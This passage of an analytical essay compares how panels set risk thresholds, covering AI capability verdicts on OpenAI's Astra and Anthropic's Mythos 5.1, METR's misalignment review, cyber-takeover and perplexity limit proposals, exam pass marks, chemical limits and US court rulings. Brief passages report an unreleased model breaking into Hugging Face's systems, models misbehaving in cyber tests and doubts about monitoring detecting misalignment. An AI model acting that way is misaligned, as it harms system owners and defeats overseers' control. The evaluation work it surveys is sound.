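Scores on other tests were closer to the marks. On one of Anthropic's two long virology tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 against a mark of 0.80. On a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra answered 63 per cent correctly, below OpenAI's mark of 80. But it had refused many of the questions, and OpenAI counts refusals as correct to avoid underestimating a model, which raised the score to 90 per cent. SecureBio leaves refused questions out, which would give a score of about 86 per cent. Two panels could therefore place the same answers clearly above or clearly below the mark, depending on how they treat refusals.

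Neither company bases its judgment on a single test. Astra passed three of OpenAI's four marks for the High threshold, but OpenAI thinks two of those tests may have become too easy to be useful. OpenAI also says that laboratory studies of how much the model helps people could still change its judgment.

### Experts who set the marks and experts who rate the model

For the Critical threshold in biology, OpenAI came closer to convening a standard-setting panel. It surveyed 14 outside experts and held internal discussions to choose marks for three new tests. In one, with a mark of 0.60, a model predicts how changes to a human protein affect its function. Another, with a mark of 0.75, is about how well bat coronaviruses enter the cells of different mammals. OpenAI calls the marks preliminary and admits that they were difficult to set.

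The card does not report how much the 14 experts' answers varied, so the likely difference between two such surveys is unknown. It gives Astra's best scores on the two tests as 0.40 and 0.45. A second group of experts would have had to set the protein mark a third lower, or the coronavirus mark 40 per cent lower, for Astra to reach it. The verdict looks less secure on another test, in which a model predicts whether altered virus shells will package DNA. Astra scored 0.528, so it would have reached a mark 12 per cent below OpenAI's 0.600.

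Anthropic asked experts to work with the model directly on catastrophic scenarios and rate its help from 0, no better than a textbook or simple web search, to 4, comparable to a world-leading expert. Two chemistry experts gave it a 3, comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it a 0. The median is 3, but it would have been 0 if one of the first two experts had been replaced by someone who agreed with the third. The experts may have tried different scenarios, which could explain part of the gap. Even so, three ratings are too few to predict how another panel of chemists would rate the model.

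Anthropic's other human trial leaves room for disagreement about the threshold for novel weapons, which a model crosses if it can replace scarce experts. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using AI models, planned a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists were plant-disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

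A panel could take this as a sign that the model was beginning to replace specialists. Anthropic gave more weight to other evidence, including the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgment and mistakes that only an expert would catch. It placed the model below the threshold "with some uncertainty". Anthropic's reading is reasonable because the trial did not test weapons or compare the teams with the few world-leading specialists whom the threshold concerns, but another panel might have weighed the same results differently.

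Both developers used tests from SecureBio and from Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company whose virus-shell test appears in both cards. Their agreement on biology is therefore not fully independent.

### OpenAI's finding that Astra reached Critical

OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical threshold for cyber capabilities. It had drawn this conclusion the night before from expert assessments and a few days of internal tests. By 1 September, OpenAI was satisfied that the model met the threshold. It had rated an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High because that model could find flaws and parts of attacks but could not complete autonomous attacks on hardened targets.

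The main evidence came from tests in which experts gave Astra a goal and supervised it without offering ideas. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used web browser and turned them into a working attack in 29 hours. The experts then discovered that their copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In a separate test, it gained control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

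OpenAI's threshold requires this ability across "many" hardened critical systems. These expert-led tests showed success against two products, and OpenAI judged that these, together with results from other tests, were enough to represent many.

The security company Irregular tested Astra for OpenAI on 226 challenges in attacking real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its successes included finding previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But it solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. A panel might well have left Astra at High if it had only Irregular's results, and chosen Critical if it had only OpenAI's expert tests.

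The two sets of tests were run under different conditions, so their results do not contradict each other. OpenAI allowed web access and up to 64 copies of the model working together, while Irregular's tests ran without public internet access. The targets may also have differed in how well they were protected. A panel's verdict can therefore depend heavily on which tests it sees, even if its members agree with one another.

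A panel that relied on headline scores could also have misjudged Astra. The model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into attacks, but OpenAI suspects that the score is inflated because the model had learned about some of the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and used another it remembered instead. OpenAI then built a version of the test with flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended, and Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

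Timing may also have influenced the verdict. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but a panel meeting just after such a breach may be more willing to call a model Critical than one meeting a few months earlier. OpenAI also had new evidence from tests of Astra, so the effect of the incident cannot be separated from that of the tests.

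That same week, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its strongest model yet in cyber, but it had no threshold to measure the model against. Both companies ran two public tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. But OpenAI had changed ExploitBench's scoring and testing setup, so a small difference in scores would not show which model was more dangerous.

The two companies' release decisions were more alike than their ratings. Both gave the public a version with extra safeguards and reserved the most sensitive cyber work for vetted users. But Anthropic lets every Fable 5.1 user search source code for flaws, while OpenAI restricts large-scale automated searches to its trusted-access programme. The rating mattered more before release, because OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a Critical model even inside the company. In August OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security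 controls.

### Judges from outside the companies

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, has applied one set of thresholds to several companies' models. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses a yellow line, beyond which a model needs stronger safeguards, and a red line, beyond which its developer should suspend development or release. The laboratory found that no model had crossed a red line, and none had crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. For biology and chemistry, it could not rule out that most of the models had crossed the yellow line.

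That last finding covers more models than the developers' own precautions did. When the laboratory published it in July 2025, Anthropic had applied its stronger safeguards only to Claude Opus 4. The laboratory may have set a lower threshold or required less proof than the developers did. Because it used the same tests and thresholds for every model, its verdicts reflect differences between models much more reliably than verdicts from two different companies do. But any bias in its thresholds would affect every model it tested.

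Government institutes and specialist testers usually measure a model and leave the classification to the developer. AISI reported success rates for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 and described what they imply, but did not assign a rating equivalent to High or Critical. SecureBio and Irregular also supplied results for OpenAI to interpret. These testers provided valuable evidence but did not act as second panels, because they did not say whether the model had crossed the company's threshold.

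METR did give a second verdict, but on overall risk rather than a capability threshold. In August 2026 Anthropic said there was a low risk that its own models would cause catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions. It had previously called the risk very low, but became less certain after its models misbehaved in cyber tests. METR published its review in October. METR's best guess was that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. It attributed much less of this to Anthropic's safeguards and training.

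METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and they made the company's monitoring look weaker than it did from the public evidence alone.

Of these cases, METR's review comes closest to giving a second panel the same evidence and the same question. METR knew Anthropic's answer and worked from Anthropic's account, so the review was not blind, and this could have drawn METR towards the same conclusion. METR's reasons are more informative than its agreement. If the next models are much more capable but the safeguards stay the same, METR's main reason for calling the risk low will weaken, while Anthropic could still cite its safeguards. Two panels that agree one year could then disagree the next,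 even if neither has changed its standards.

### What precaution hides

Both companies' verdicts on known biological weapons have remained precautionary for more than a year. Each new verdict also relies on earlier ones. Anthropic's main reason for treating Mythos 5.1 as over the threshold is that it is generally more capable than models the company had already treated that way. Anthropic does not indicate that it asked a new group to judge the question without knowing the earlier answer. Matching verdicts on successive models therefore show consistency over time but do not establish that different panels agree.

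Precaution can also leave outside panels and other reviewers with less evidence. Anthropic explains that once it has safeguards in place, it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed the threshold. This is a sensible use of staff time if the safeguards would be the same either way, but the question becomes important again if the company later wants to relax them.

The wording of a verdict can make it seem more certain than it is. In the summary of its card, Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 "has CB-1 capabilities", meaning that it is over the company's threshold for known weapons. In the detailed section, Anthropic writes that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes the threshold, and concludes that the results support the view that Mythos 5.1 "may" have done so. A researcher coding the verdict would record a firm yes from the summary but a maybe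 from the detailed section.

Nobody can calculate a panel effect from these cases, because there are so few verdicts and the model, tests, wording and date all change along with the judge. The cases do show that judges can reach the same verdict without agreeing closely. OpenAI's "cannot rule out" and its later firm finding would both count as treating Astra as Critical, although the company's confidence changed considerably in the 25 days between them.

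## What makes separate panels agree more

Organisers can bring separate panels' thresholds closer together by changing who sits on the panels, what information they see and how they define the question. Some of these measures mostly increase agreement within a single panel, and some would produce just as much agreement if the shared threshold were wrong. Several AI researchers want to replace much of the panel's judgment with a common test or measurement, but somebody must still decide which result counts as too high.

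### More judges and more panels

Adding judges helps most when individual judges differ widely. In the Canadian dental exercise, the judges' marks had a standard deviation of about 16.5, and each panel had 17 or 18 members. That variation alone would leave two such panels about 4.5 marks apart on average, compared with about 2.2 marks for panels four times as large. Larger panels would hardly have narrowed the Malaysian dentists' 16.5-point gap, because the judges within each panel already agreed closely.

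Averaging the thresholds from several panels also reduces the panel effect, as the variance model implies, but only if the panels are independent. If the same facilitator nudges every panel's threshold upwards, averaging does not remove that bias.

Averaging can also produce a threshold that no panel would defend. The European and German safe intakes for bisphenol A are 0.2 and 200 nanograms. Their midpoint is about 100, and their geometric mean, which suits ratios better, is about 6. Neither agency's reasoning supports either figure. When panels are that far apart, the second threshold is more useful as a sign that they disagree about what counts as harm than as a number to average.

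### Training, performance data and discussion

The repeated exam exercises in Sweden, Canada, Malaysia and the United States differed in many ways besides training, so comparing them cannot isolate its effect. An experiment could do so by assigning judges to panels at random, training only some of the panels, and comparing how much the panel averages vary within each group. It would need many panels. With only four trained and four untrained panels, the trained panels' averages would have to be about a third as spread out as the untrained panels' for a difference that large to arise by chance less than one time in 20.

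Performance data can move a threshold without bringing panels closer. When the Canadian dentists saw how many candidates would fail, both panels lowered their Bookmark thresholds by 8 or 9 marks, but the gap between them grew slightly, from 1.5 marks to 2.1. The panels had little room to converge, though, because they started so close.

The online experiment on quality improvement provides the most direct evidence on the effect of discussion, because it recorded four panels' views before and after they debated. Debate increased agreement within each panel but not between panels, so measuring only agreement within panels would have made it look successful. The medical panels that worked by mail also suggest that separate panels can agree without their members meeting.

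Discussion may still be worthwhile, since it can show members that they have overlooked a study or misread a question. To see how discussion affects agreement, organisers could record each member's judgment beforehand and run at least two separate groups.

### Balanced membership

Balancing the professions on each panel removes differences caused by chance variation in who is available. Suppose surgeons would set a pass mark 10 points higher than physicians on average, and half of the available experts belong to each profession. Two panels of ten chosen at random would typically differ by about 1.8 points from their mix alone. Putting five of each profession on every panel would eliminate that difference. The benefit is much larger when the alternative is one panel of surgeons and one of physicians, which would differ by 10 points.

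The cataract study partly fits this pattern. The two multispecialty panels rated similar shares of the scenarios inappropriate, both far larger than the ophthalmologists' share, but they still disagreed about many actual operations. Organisers can also balance panels only on the characteristics they think of, and the Malaysian panels finished far apart even though the researchers had matched them for specialism, experience and rank.

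An organiser could also balance opinions by putting known sceptics and enthusiasts on every panel, which keeps their disagreement visible. Excluding people with unusual views would bring panels closer too, but it would hide the disagreement. If experts' preferred thresholds follow a bell curve and the organiser drops everyone more than one standard deviation from the average, the typical gap between panels falls by almost half, even though no expert has changed their mind. A panel that included the excluded third could still choose a very different threshold.

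### How organisers can manufacture agreement

Giving panels a number is probably the easiest way to make them agree more. Suppose two panels would have chosen pass marks of 60 and 70, but the organiser tells both that last year's mark was 62. If each panel moves halfway towards that figure, they finish at 61 and 66, and the gap shrinks from 10 points to 5. If the organiser had mistakenly told them 40, they would have finished at 50 and 55, also 5 points apart. Agreement improves by the same amount whether or not the figure is sensible. Organisers could test for this by giving some panels a deliberately altered figure, checking whether their marks follow it, and then discarding those marks.

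A dominant member can increase agreement within a panel but reduce agreement between panels. In an invented panel of ten, nine members favour a mark of 60 and a forceful tenth favours 80, so the average is 62. If the nine move halfway towards the tenth, the average rises to 71 and the standard deviation halves, from 6.3 to 3.2. In a second panel, nine members also favour 60 but the forceful tenth favours 40, so the same shift would lower the average from 58 to 49. Both panels would report that discussion had brought their members closer together, but the gap between the panels' averages would have grown from 4 points to 22. If the members had instead moved towards their own panel's average, the gap would have stayed at 4.

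Shared instructions can have the same effect as giving every panel a number if they contain part of the answer. A facilitator who tells every panel that a borderline candidate "should manage about two-thirds of the routine questions" has largely set the pass mark already. Reusing the same people has a similar but less obvious effect, as when most members of the PFOA teams returned for PFOS.

### When a shared definition clears up a misunderstanding

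Even so, some disagreement between panels comes from misunderstanding and isn't worth preserving. The Canadian judge who pictured an average candidate instead of a borderline one was answering the wrong question. Similarly, two panels could agree on every fact but reach opposite verdicts because they interpreted Anthropic's research threshold differently. A clearer definition would remove that disagreement and still leave each panel to reach its own conclusion about the model.

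This reply holds for definitions that only settle what the question means, but organisers cannot always tell whether a definition does only that. To check, they could have two groups each write a reasonable definition, then give each definition to two panels. If the panels with the first definition choose 60 and 61 and those with the second choose 70 and 72, judges apply a given definition consistently, but the choice of definition moves the threshold by about 10 points. An organiser who had used only the first definition would have seen a gap of one point. Organisers could run the same check on the earthquake committee's instruction to estimate the whole community's range of views, which is a definition of this kind.

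A definition can also produce agreement while failing to capture what people wanted to measure. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want to limit how much computing power AI companies use to make their models more capable. They aim for a definition that reasonable experts would apply in largely the same way, even if those experts disagree about which activities improve AI. They point out that counting everything an AI company does would meet all their requirements. Two panels could hardly disagree about how to apply that definition, but it would restrict safety research as much as anything else. They therefore propose a narrower definition that is harder to apply, and suggest dropping some of its exemptions if judging them proves too difficult.

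### Shared methods for chemical limits

Deveau and colleagues trace differences between workplace limits to risk policy, scientific method and access to data. They recommend that the bodies that set limits harmonise their methods for assessing risk, which would address the differences in method. Sharing documents would address the differences in access to data. Nordic countries and the American agency NIOSH have already published joint reviews of the evidence on some chemicals. Two governments that use the same review can still set different limits if they accept different levels of risk.

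The results of shared rules also depend on who applies them. EU law requires safe exposure levels for chemicals that companies make or import in quantities above 10 tonnes, and regulators provide extensive guidance on how to derive them. Deveau and colleagues advise some caution with these levels because nobody has to peer-review them and the people who derive them need no particular qualification.

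To measure the effect of harmonisation, researchers would need limits that the same bodies derived separately before and after adopting a common method. The survey of 18 lists could not provide such limits. The comparison of five European and German rulebooks gives some idea of the possible gain, since a common rulebook would remove the differences of up to 17-fold caused by their default uncertainty factors.

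How much a common uncertainty factor helps depends on where the panels diverged. With one, the two Australian limits for PFOS would differ twofold instead of twentyfold. It could not close the gap between Health Canada and the US Environmental Protection Agency, because one relied on animal studies and the other on human studies, and a common factor does not settle which studies to believe.

### A common minimum for cyberattacks

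For AI models, Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum threshold shared by all developers, though a company could adopt a stricter one. The threshold is based on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network. Every model would get 100 million tokens per attempt and the same harness, the software that lets it use tools, and the testers would fix the number of attempts in advance. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once its model's rate of complete takeovers was distinguishable from zero.

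Anterola and colleagues express that condition as a confidence bound. If a model succeeds in 2 of 10 attempts, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 2.5 to 56 per cent. If the true rate were at the lower end, there would be only a one-in-40 chance of two or more successes; if it were at the upper end, there would be the same chance of two or fewer. The model crosses the threshold because the lower end is above zero.

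One lucky attempt can still decide the verdict, although the lower bound is meant to prevent this. A single success gives a lower bound above zero whether the model made 10 attempts (0.25 per cent) or 1,000 (0.0025 per cent). The rule therefore tests only whether the model succeeded at least once, so its strictness depends partly on the number of attempts.

| True rate of takeovers | Chance of crossing in 10 attempts | Chance of crossing in 50 attempts | Chance that two separate 10-attempt tests disagree |
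|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 17% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | 48% |
| 20% | 89% | Over 99% | 19% |
| 60% | Over 99% | Over 99% | Under 1% |

If a model succeeds on 5 per cent of attempts, two groups that follow the rule exactly and run 10 attempts each would reach opposite verdicts almost half the time. Fixing the number of attempts in advance prevents a tester from continuing until a model succeeds, or quitting before it does, but a developer that wants to avoid the threshold can still argue for a small number at the start.

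Anterola and colleagues argue that a boundary between zero and anything above it is harder to dispute than one at 5 per cent, because nobody has to defend a particular percentage. The results from April 2026 partly support them. GPT-5.5 succeeded twice in one set of 10 attempts and three times in another, which puts the lower bound on its success rate at 2.5 per cent and 6.7 per cent respectively. If the rule required the lower bound to exceed 5 per cent, the verdict would depend on which set a panel used. GPT-5.5 crosses the zero boundary in both sets, as does Claude Mythos Preview. No model released before 2026 had taken over the whole network, so the first success marked a real change.

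Their other argument is weaker. They write that the first takeovers came at the point where OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute had independently identified a meaningful threshold. But OpenAI had already rated GPT-5.3 Codex "High" in February, although that model had never completed the attack, so its experts had evidently set the threshold below the level at which the first takeover occurred. The institute does not assign such ratings.

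The zero boundary also depends on the test. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that a model with no successes at 100 million tokens might succeed with more, which is why they fix the budget. A panel that chose a budget ten times larger would probably have put the boundary at an earlier model, and one that used the institute's second network, Cooling Tower, would have put it at a later one. Critics who would have disputed a 5 per cent cut can instead dispute the network, the budget or the number of attempts.

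A small change to the rule, requiring the bound to exceed 1 per cent, would make the bound useful. One success in 10 would no longer be enough, but two would. Someone would then have to justify the 1 per cent figure, which is the argument the zero boundary was supposed to avoid. Even without that change, the proposal would remove several causes of disagreement, since both companies would use the same task, budget and scoring. Anterola and colleagues also plan higher thresholds for finding unknown flaws and attacking well-defended systems, where they think the live policy question now lies.

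### A limit based on how well models predict text

In late 2026 the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic discussed a measure that needs no simulated attack. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers compare their models by perplexity. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token of a text. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about text it has not seen. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, also called the loss, and lower values are better.

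Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not to cross them until people can understand and monitor AI well enough. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the proposal and points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-word passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000. If one splits the passage into 1,250 tokens and the other into 1,600, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.625, so a limit of 0.70 would stop only the second. Dividing by words instead would give both a loss of 1, and OpenAI staff replied that such an adjustment would not be hard.

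The companies also test on different material. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) explains that OpenAI calculated its scores on its own internal source code, which other companies do not have. Even OpenAI's own scores may not be fully comparable with each other, because GPT-4o divides text differently from GPT-4, as Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes.

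On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied by publishing his company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed shared measures but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Kaplan warned that readers can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights, because each company uses its own data and units.

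Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that Pachocki himself named comparison between companies as a difficulty, but they think a third party could fairly easily solve it by building a shared dataset. They worry more about gaming. For example, a company could train a capable model never to use the letter Z, which would make its perplexity infinite on any text containing that letter. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones, and Pachocki does not name anyone to judge such cases.

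Kaplan's objection about what loss leaves out would apply even with a perfect common scale. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results on practice tasks. This can greatly improve the model's abilities without changing its pretraining loss. Faisal reports the figures Kaplan used, with scores from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of ability.

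| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also points to the gap between GPT-4o and o3. He adds Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Kaplan would instead combine a capability score with tests of whether models can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. That would cover more of the danger, but a panel would then have to choose a threshold for each measure and decide what to do when the measures conflict.

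Panels that agree on a scale can still choose different thresholds on it. Pachocki expects major new abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 but writes that he does not know what they will be, and he leaves the first limit to a future industry standard. One panel could reasonably choose 0.70 to stop before that range, while another chose 0.68 to see some of those abilities before stopping. A panel would also have to decide when monitoring had improved enough to lift the limit. The simplest version that Larsen and colleagues analyse would bar, for at least a few months, any model with a lower perplexity than today's. Panels could agree on that without predicting which abilities are dangerous, but the threshold would depend on when they met.

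## Whether a threshold can be defended if another panel would have set it differently

Some specialists think a threshold is arbitrary if another panel would have set it differently. Others think it can still be defended by the procedure that produced it or by its consequences. American courts generally require an agency to give reasons for its number, but not to prove that a slightly different number would be wrong. Many AI developers' thresholds would be hard to defend even by that standard, because the developers publish few reasons for choosing one level over another.

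### The charge that pass marks are arbitrary

The educational researcher Gene Glass made the best-known case against pass marks. In *Standards and Criteria* (Glass, 1976; published in a journal in 1978), he examined six ways of setting one and found each either openly arbitrary or based on arbitrary premises. He relied partly on an experiment in which eight judges set a pass mark for a 180-question professional exam by two methods. Using the Ebel method, which the Malaysian dentists also used, the judges required 69 per cent of answers to be correct. In the Nedelsky method, judges cross out the wrong answers that a borderline candidate should recognise and assume the candidate guesses among the rest. This gave a pass mark of 46 per cent. Glass estimated that 7 per cent of candidates would pass at the higher mark and 63 per cent at the lower.

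Glass also argued that there is no minimum level of competence for judges to find, because ability varies continuously. Someone could point to a slower typist who does the job well, whatever typing speed an employer sets as the minimum for a secretary. Toxicologists had abandoned a similar idea, the "minimal lethal dose", about fifty years earlier. No dose kills nearly every animal of a species while a slightly smaller dose kills none.

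James Popham and other critics replied that a pass mark can depend on judgment without being capricious. Michael Scriven thought having no standards would do more harm than having arbitrary ones. Their objection is particularly strong for licensing, because a dental board without a pass mark must license everyone or nobody.

Glass answered that arbitrary lines can cause serious disruption. In 1975 a Florida school district changed its definition of intellectual disability from an IQ below 75 to a combination of cut-offs. That September, so many pupils moved into ordinary classes that officials restored the old definition after a chaotic month. Glass would have reduced the share of pupils in special classes gradually, from 10 per cent to 7 or 8, and watched what happened. He generally preferred to judge whether performance was rising or falling, though he admitted that someone would still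 have to decide how large a fall was too much. His approach suits a programme that tracks schools over time, but it doesn't help a dental board decide about a candidate who sits the exam once.

How much a mark depends on the panel also varies. The Swedish dental panels set nearly identical marks, while the Malaysian panels' marks were far apart. If a mark is arbitrary because it depends on who was invited, the Swedish marks were much less arbitrary than the Malaysian ones. Glass's argument is therefore a better reason to measure how much marks differ between panels than to give up pass marks.

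### Defending the procedure instead of the number

*Module 18 Standard setting I Traditional Methods* (2025), a teaching text on the website of the National Council on Measurement in Education, describes how a growing number of specialists responded to this debate by no longer treating a panel's pass mark as an estimate of something that already exists. Michael Zieky of ETS later wrote that pass marks are constructed, not found. Gregory Cizek compared standard setting with due process in law. On his view, a board can defend its pass mark if it adopted a rational set of rules and followed them properly. A second panel's different mark would not discredit the first, just as a jury's verdict can be legitimate even if another jury might have decided otherwise.

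A sound procedure can be used to defend two incompatible results. The two Malaysian panels followed the same steps, so their records would look equally good even though their marks differed by 16.5 points. The European and German agencies also followed documented methods, yet they set safe intakes of bisphenol A that differed a thousandfold.

A defender could reply that these procedures were incomplete, because a sound one includes a second panel or at least an estimate of the panel effect. Kane's approach allows for this, since he wanted evidence of consistency and comparisons with outside information as well as a good procedure. The reply is convincing, but it means a board must defend the mark partly by its reproducibility. If the two panels set very different marks, the board has to explain why it chose one over the other, and it cannot justify the choice by saying that both panels followed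 the rules.

Good procedure is even less sufficient to defend a chemical limit, because the dose that harms people does not depend on what a panel decides. If new studies show harm below the limit, it is unsafe however well the panel documented its choice. For exams, too, ETS's *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement* advises practitioners to validate cut scores and be prepared to change them if experience shows that they are not serving their purpose.

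### Judging a threshold by its consequences

Dorn writes in *Cut scores and democracy* that Scriven and Popham justified arbitrary cut scores by their use in improving education, not by their technical merits. The same reasoning can apply to any threshold: if it does more good than the alternatives, it doesn't matter that another panel would have set it differently, unless the other threshold would have changed a decision. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic used different reference scores for the same virology test, but this had no effect on their verdicts in September 2026. The gap between the two Canadian dental panels' marks, however, would have changed the result for about 27 people.

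Glass anticipated this defence too. To choose a pass mark by its consequences, an analyst must decide how bad it is to fail a competent person compared with passing an incompetent one. People would disagree widely about this, so the method only moves the arbitrary choice to a later step in the calculation. He cited an experiment in which pupils learned algebra to different levels of mastery. Those required to reach 95 per cent mastery did best on an achievement test, but those required to reach 85 per cent had the best attitudes to algebra. The best requirement therefore depended on how someone weighted the two outcomes.

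The weights don't need to be exact, though. In an invented example, an agency tests 1,000 products, of which 100 are hazardous. The hazardous products score 70 on average and the safe ones 50. Each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. One panel would restrict every product that scores above 60, and another every product above 65. The table also includes a stricter threshold of 55.

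| Threshold | False alarms (safe products restricted) | Missed hazards | Total cost if one miss is as bad as 10 false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 278 | 7 | 344 |
| 60 | 143 | 16 | 301 |
| 65 | 60 | 31 | 369 |

Lowering the threshold from 65 to 60 catches 15 more hazards but adds 83 false alarms, or about 5.5 for each extra hazard caught. Lowering it again, to 55, adds nearly 15 false alarms for each further hazard. Anyone who thinks a miss is between 6 and 14 times as bad as a false alarm would therefore choose 60 from these three thresholds. Two panels could differ more than twofold on that ratio and still choose the same threshold.

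Larger disagreements would still change the threshold. Someone who thinks a miss is only 3 times as bad would choose 65, and someone who thinks it is 50 times as bad would choose 55. The calculation also requires an estimate of how many products are hazardous and how they score. A testing agency may have records to base this estimate on for an established type of product, but nobody has them for a new kind of AI model.

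### What the testing profession asks for

The main professional rules for American tests are the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three professional associations publish jointly. Standard 5.21 of the current edition, from 2014, requires clear documentation of the reasons and procedures behind a cut score. In their comment on it, the associations ask boards to report how much the panel's members varied, where applicable. They also ask for an estimate, whenever feasible, of how much the cut score would vary if a comparable panel repeated the procedure.

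A second panel would provide that estimate. But the phrase "whenever feasible" gives a board that can afford only one panel a reason to leave the estimate out. The associations also set no maximum for the variation, so a board could comply even if it reported that another panel might have set a mark 10 points higher.

Other parts of the 2014 edition are closer to the argument from consequences. When feasible and appropriate, boards should use data on how test scores relate to relevant outcomes. For licensing exams, the pass mark should depend on the skills the occupation requires, and boards should not adjust it to control how many people pass. The standards committee has said it hopes to be more open about disagreement among its members.

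### Why 0.08 and not 0.07 or 0.09

American courts examined one threshold and the nearby alternatives in unusual detail. In 1997 the EPA limited ozone in outdoor air to 0.08 parts per million, averaged over eight hours, after also considering 0.07 and 0.09. The EPA believed that ozone might do some harm at any concentration, so it could not defend 0.08 as the point where harm begins.

In *American Trucking Associations, Inc. v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1999), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit ruled that EPA had failed to explain "how much is too much". EPA had argued that the effects of ozone were less certain and less severe at lower levels. The judges replied that this is true at every level, so the same argument could justify almost any threshold. They compared EPA to someone who is told to pick "big guys" and promises to consider height and weight,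 but never says how tall or how heavy. They were also not persuaded by the opposition of EPA's scientific advisers to going below 0.08 parts per million, because the advisers had given no specific reasons.

In *Whitman v. American Trucking Assns., Inc.* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned that part of the ruling. The Clean Air Act requires limits that are "requisite" to protect public health, which the Court took to mean sufficient but not more than necessary. It considered this enough guidance and noted that it had never required a law to specify how much harm is too much. The Court therefore held that Congress had not given EPA too much power, but left open whether EPA had used that power reasonably.

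The lower court, the D.C. Circuit, took up that question in *American Trucking Associations, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2002) and upheld 0.08. Of the ten EPA advisers who had given an opinion on the level, eight favoured 0.08 or higher, and the other two accepted anything from 0.07 to 0.09 and called the choice a matter of policy. The court allowed EPA to give weight to the fact that nobody had argued for 0.07, but it was more persuaded by the lack of any clinical study of people exposed to less than 0.08. Against a higher limit, EPA had estimated that 0.09 would leave 40 to 65 per cent more children who are active outdoors with breathing effects than 0.08 would.

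The judges wrote that an agency's decision can be rational even if the same evidence would support a different one, so EPA did not have to show that 0.08 was the only reasonable choice. They took the same approach to EPA's daily limit for fine particles, which an area could exceed on about seven days a year. They had no basis for questioning EPA's choice of seven days rather than four or ten.

In the next ozone review, advisers chose a different range, recommending a limit between 0.060 and 0.070. EPA set the limit at 0.075 in 2008, and the same court upheld that health-based limit in *Mississippi v. EPA* (2013). But in *American Farm Bureau Federation v. EPA* (2009), the court sent back an annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic metre for fine particles, the same level it had upheld in 2002. EPA had kept the limit after a new review without adequately explaining why it still gave enough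 protection. Whether the same limit was defensible therefore depended on the evidence and EPA's explanation.

### Workplace limits that had to stand alone

OSHA has to show more before it tightens a limit. In the 1980 benzene case, *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*, the Supreme Court rejected OSHA's attempt to lower the benzene limit from 10 parts per million to 1. The lead opinion required OSHA first to show that existing exposures posed a significant risk. In its examples, a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from drinking chlorinated water was clearly not significant, but a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from breathing petrol vapour significant. These risks differ by a factor of a million, so OSHA had a great deal of room to decide where between them a risk becomes significant.

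In 1989, OSHA issued a single rule covering 428 substances, which lowered 212 limits and added 164 new ones. Another federal appeals court struck down the whole rule in *American Federation of Labor v. Occupational Safety and Health Administration* (1992). The court accepted that OSHA could deal with many substances together, but it required evidence and an explanation for each limit. OSHA had to estimate the risk from each substance and explain why that risk was significant. The court also objected that OSHA had not properly explained its safety factors, the margins it had left between its limits and the doses shown to be harmful. A panel that divided by 10 only out of habit would face the same objection.

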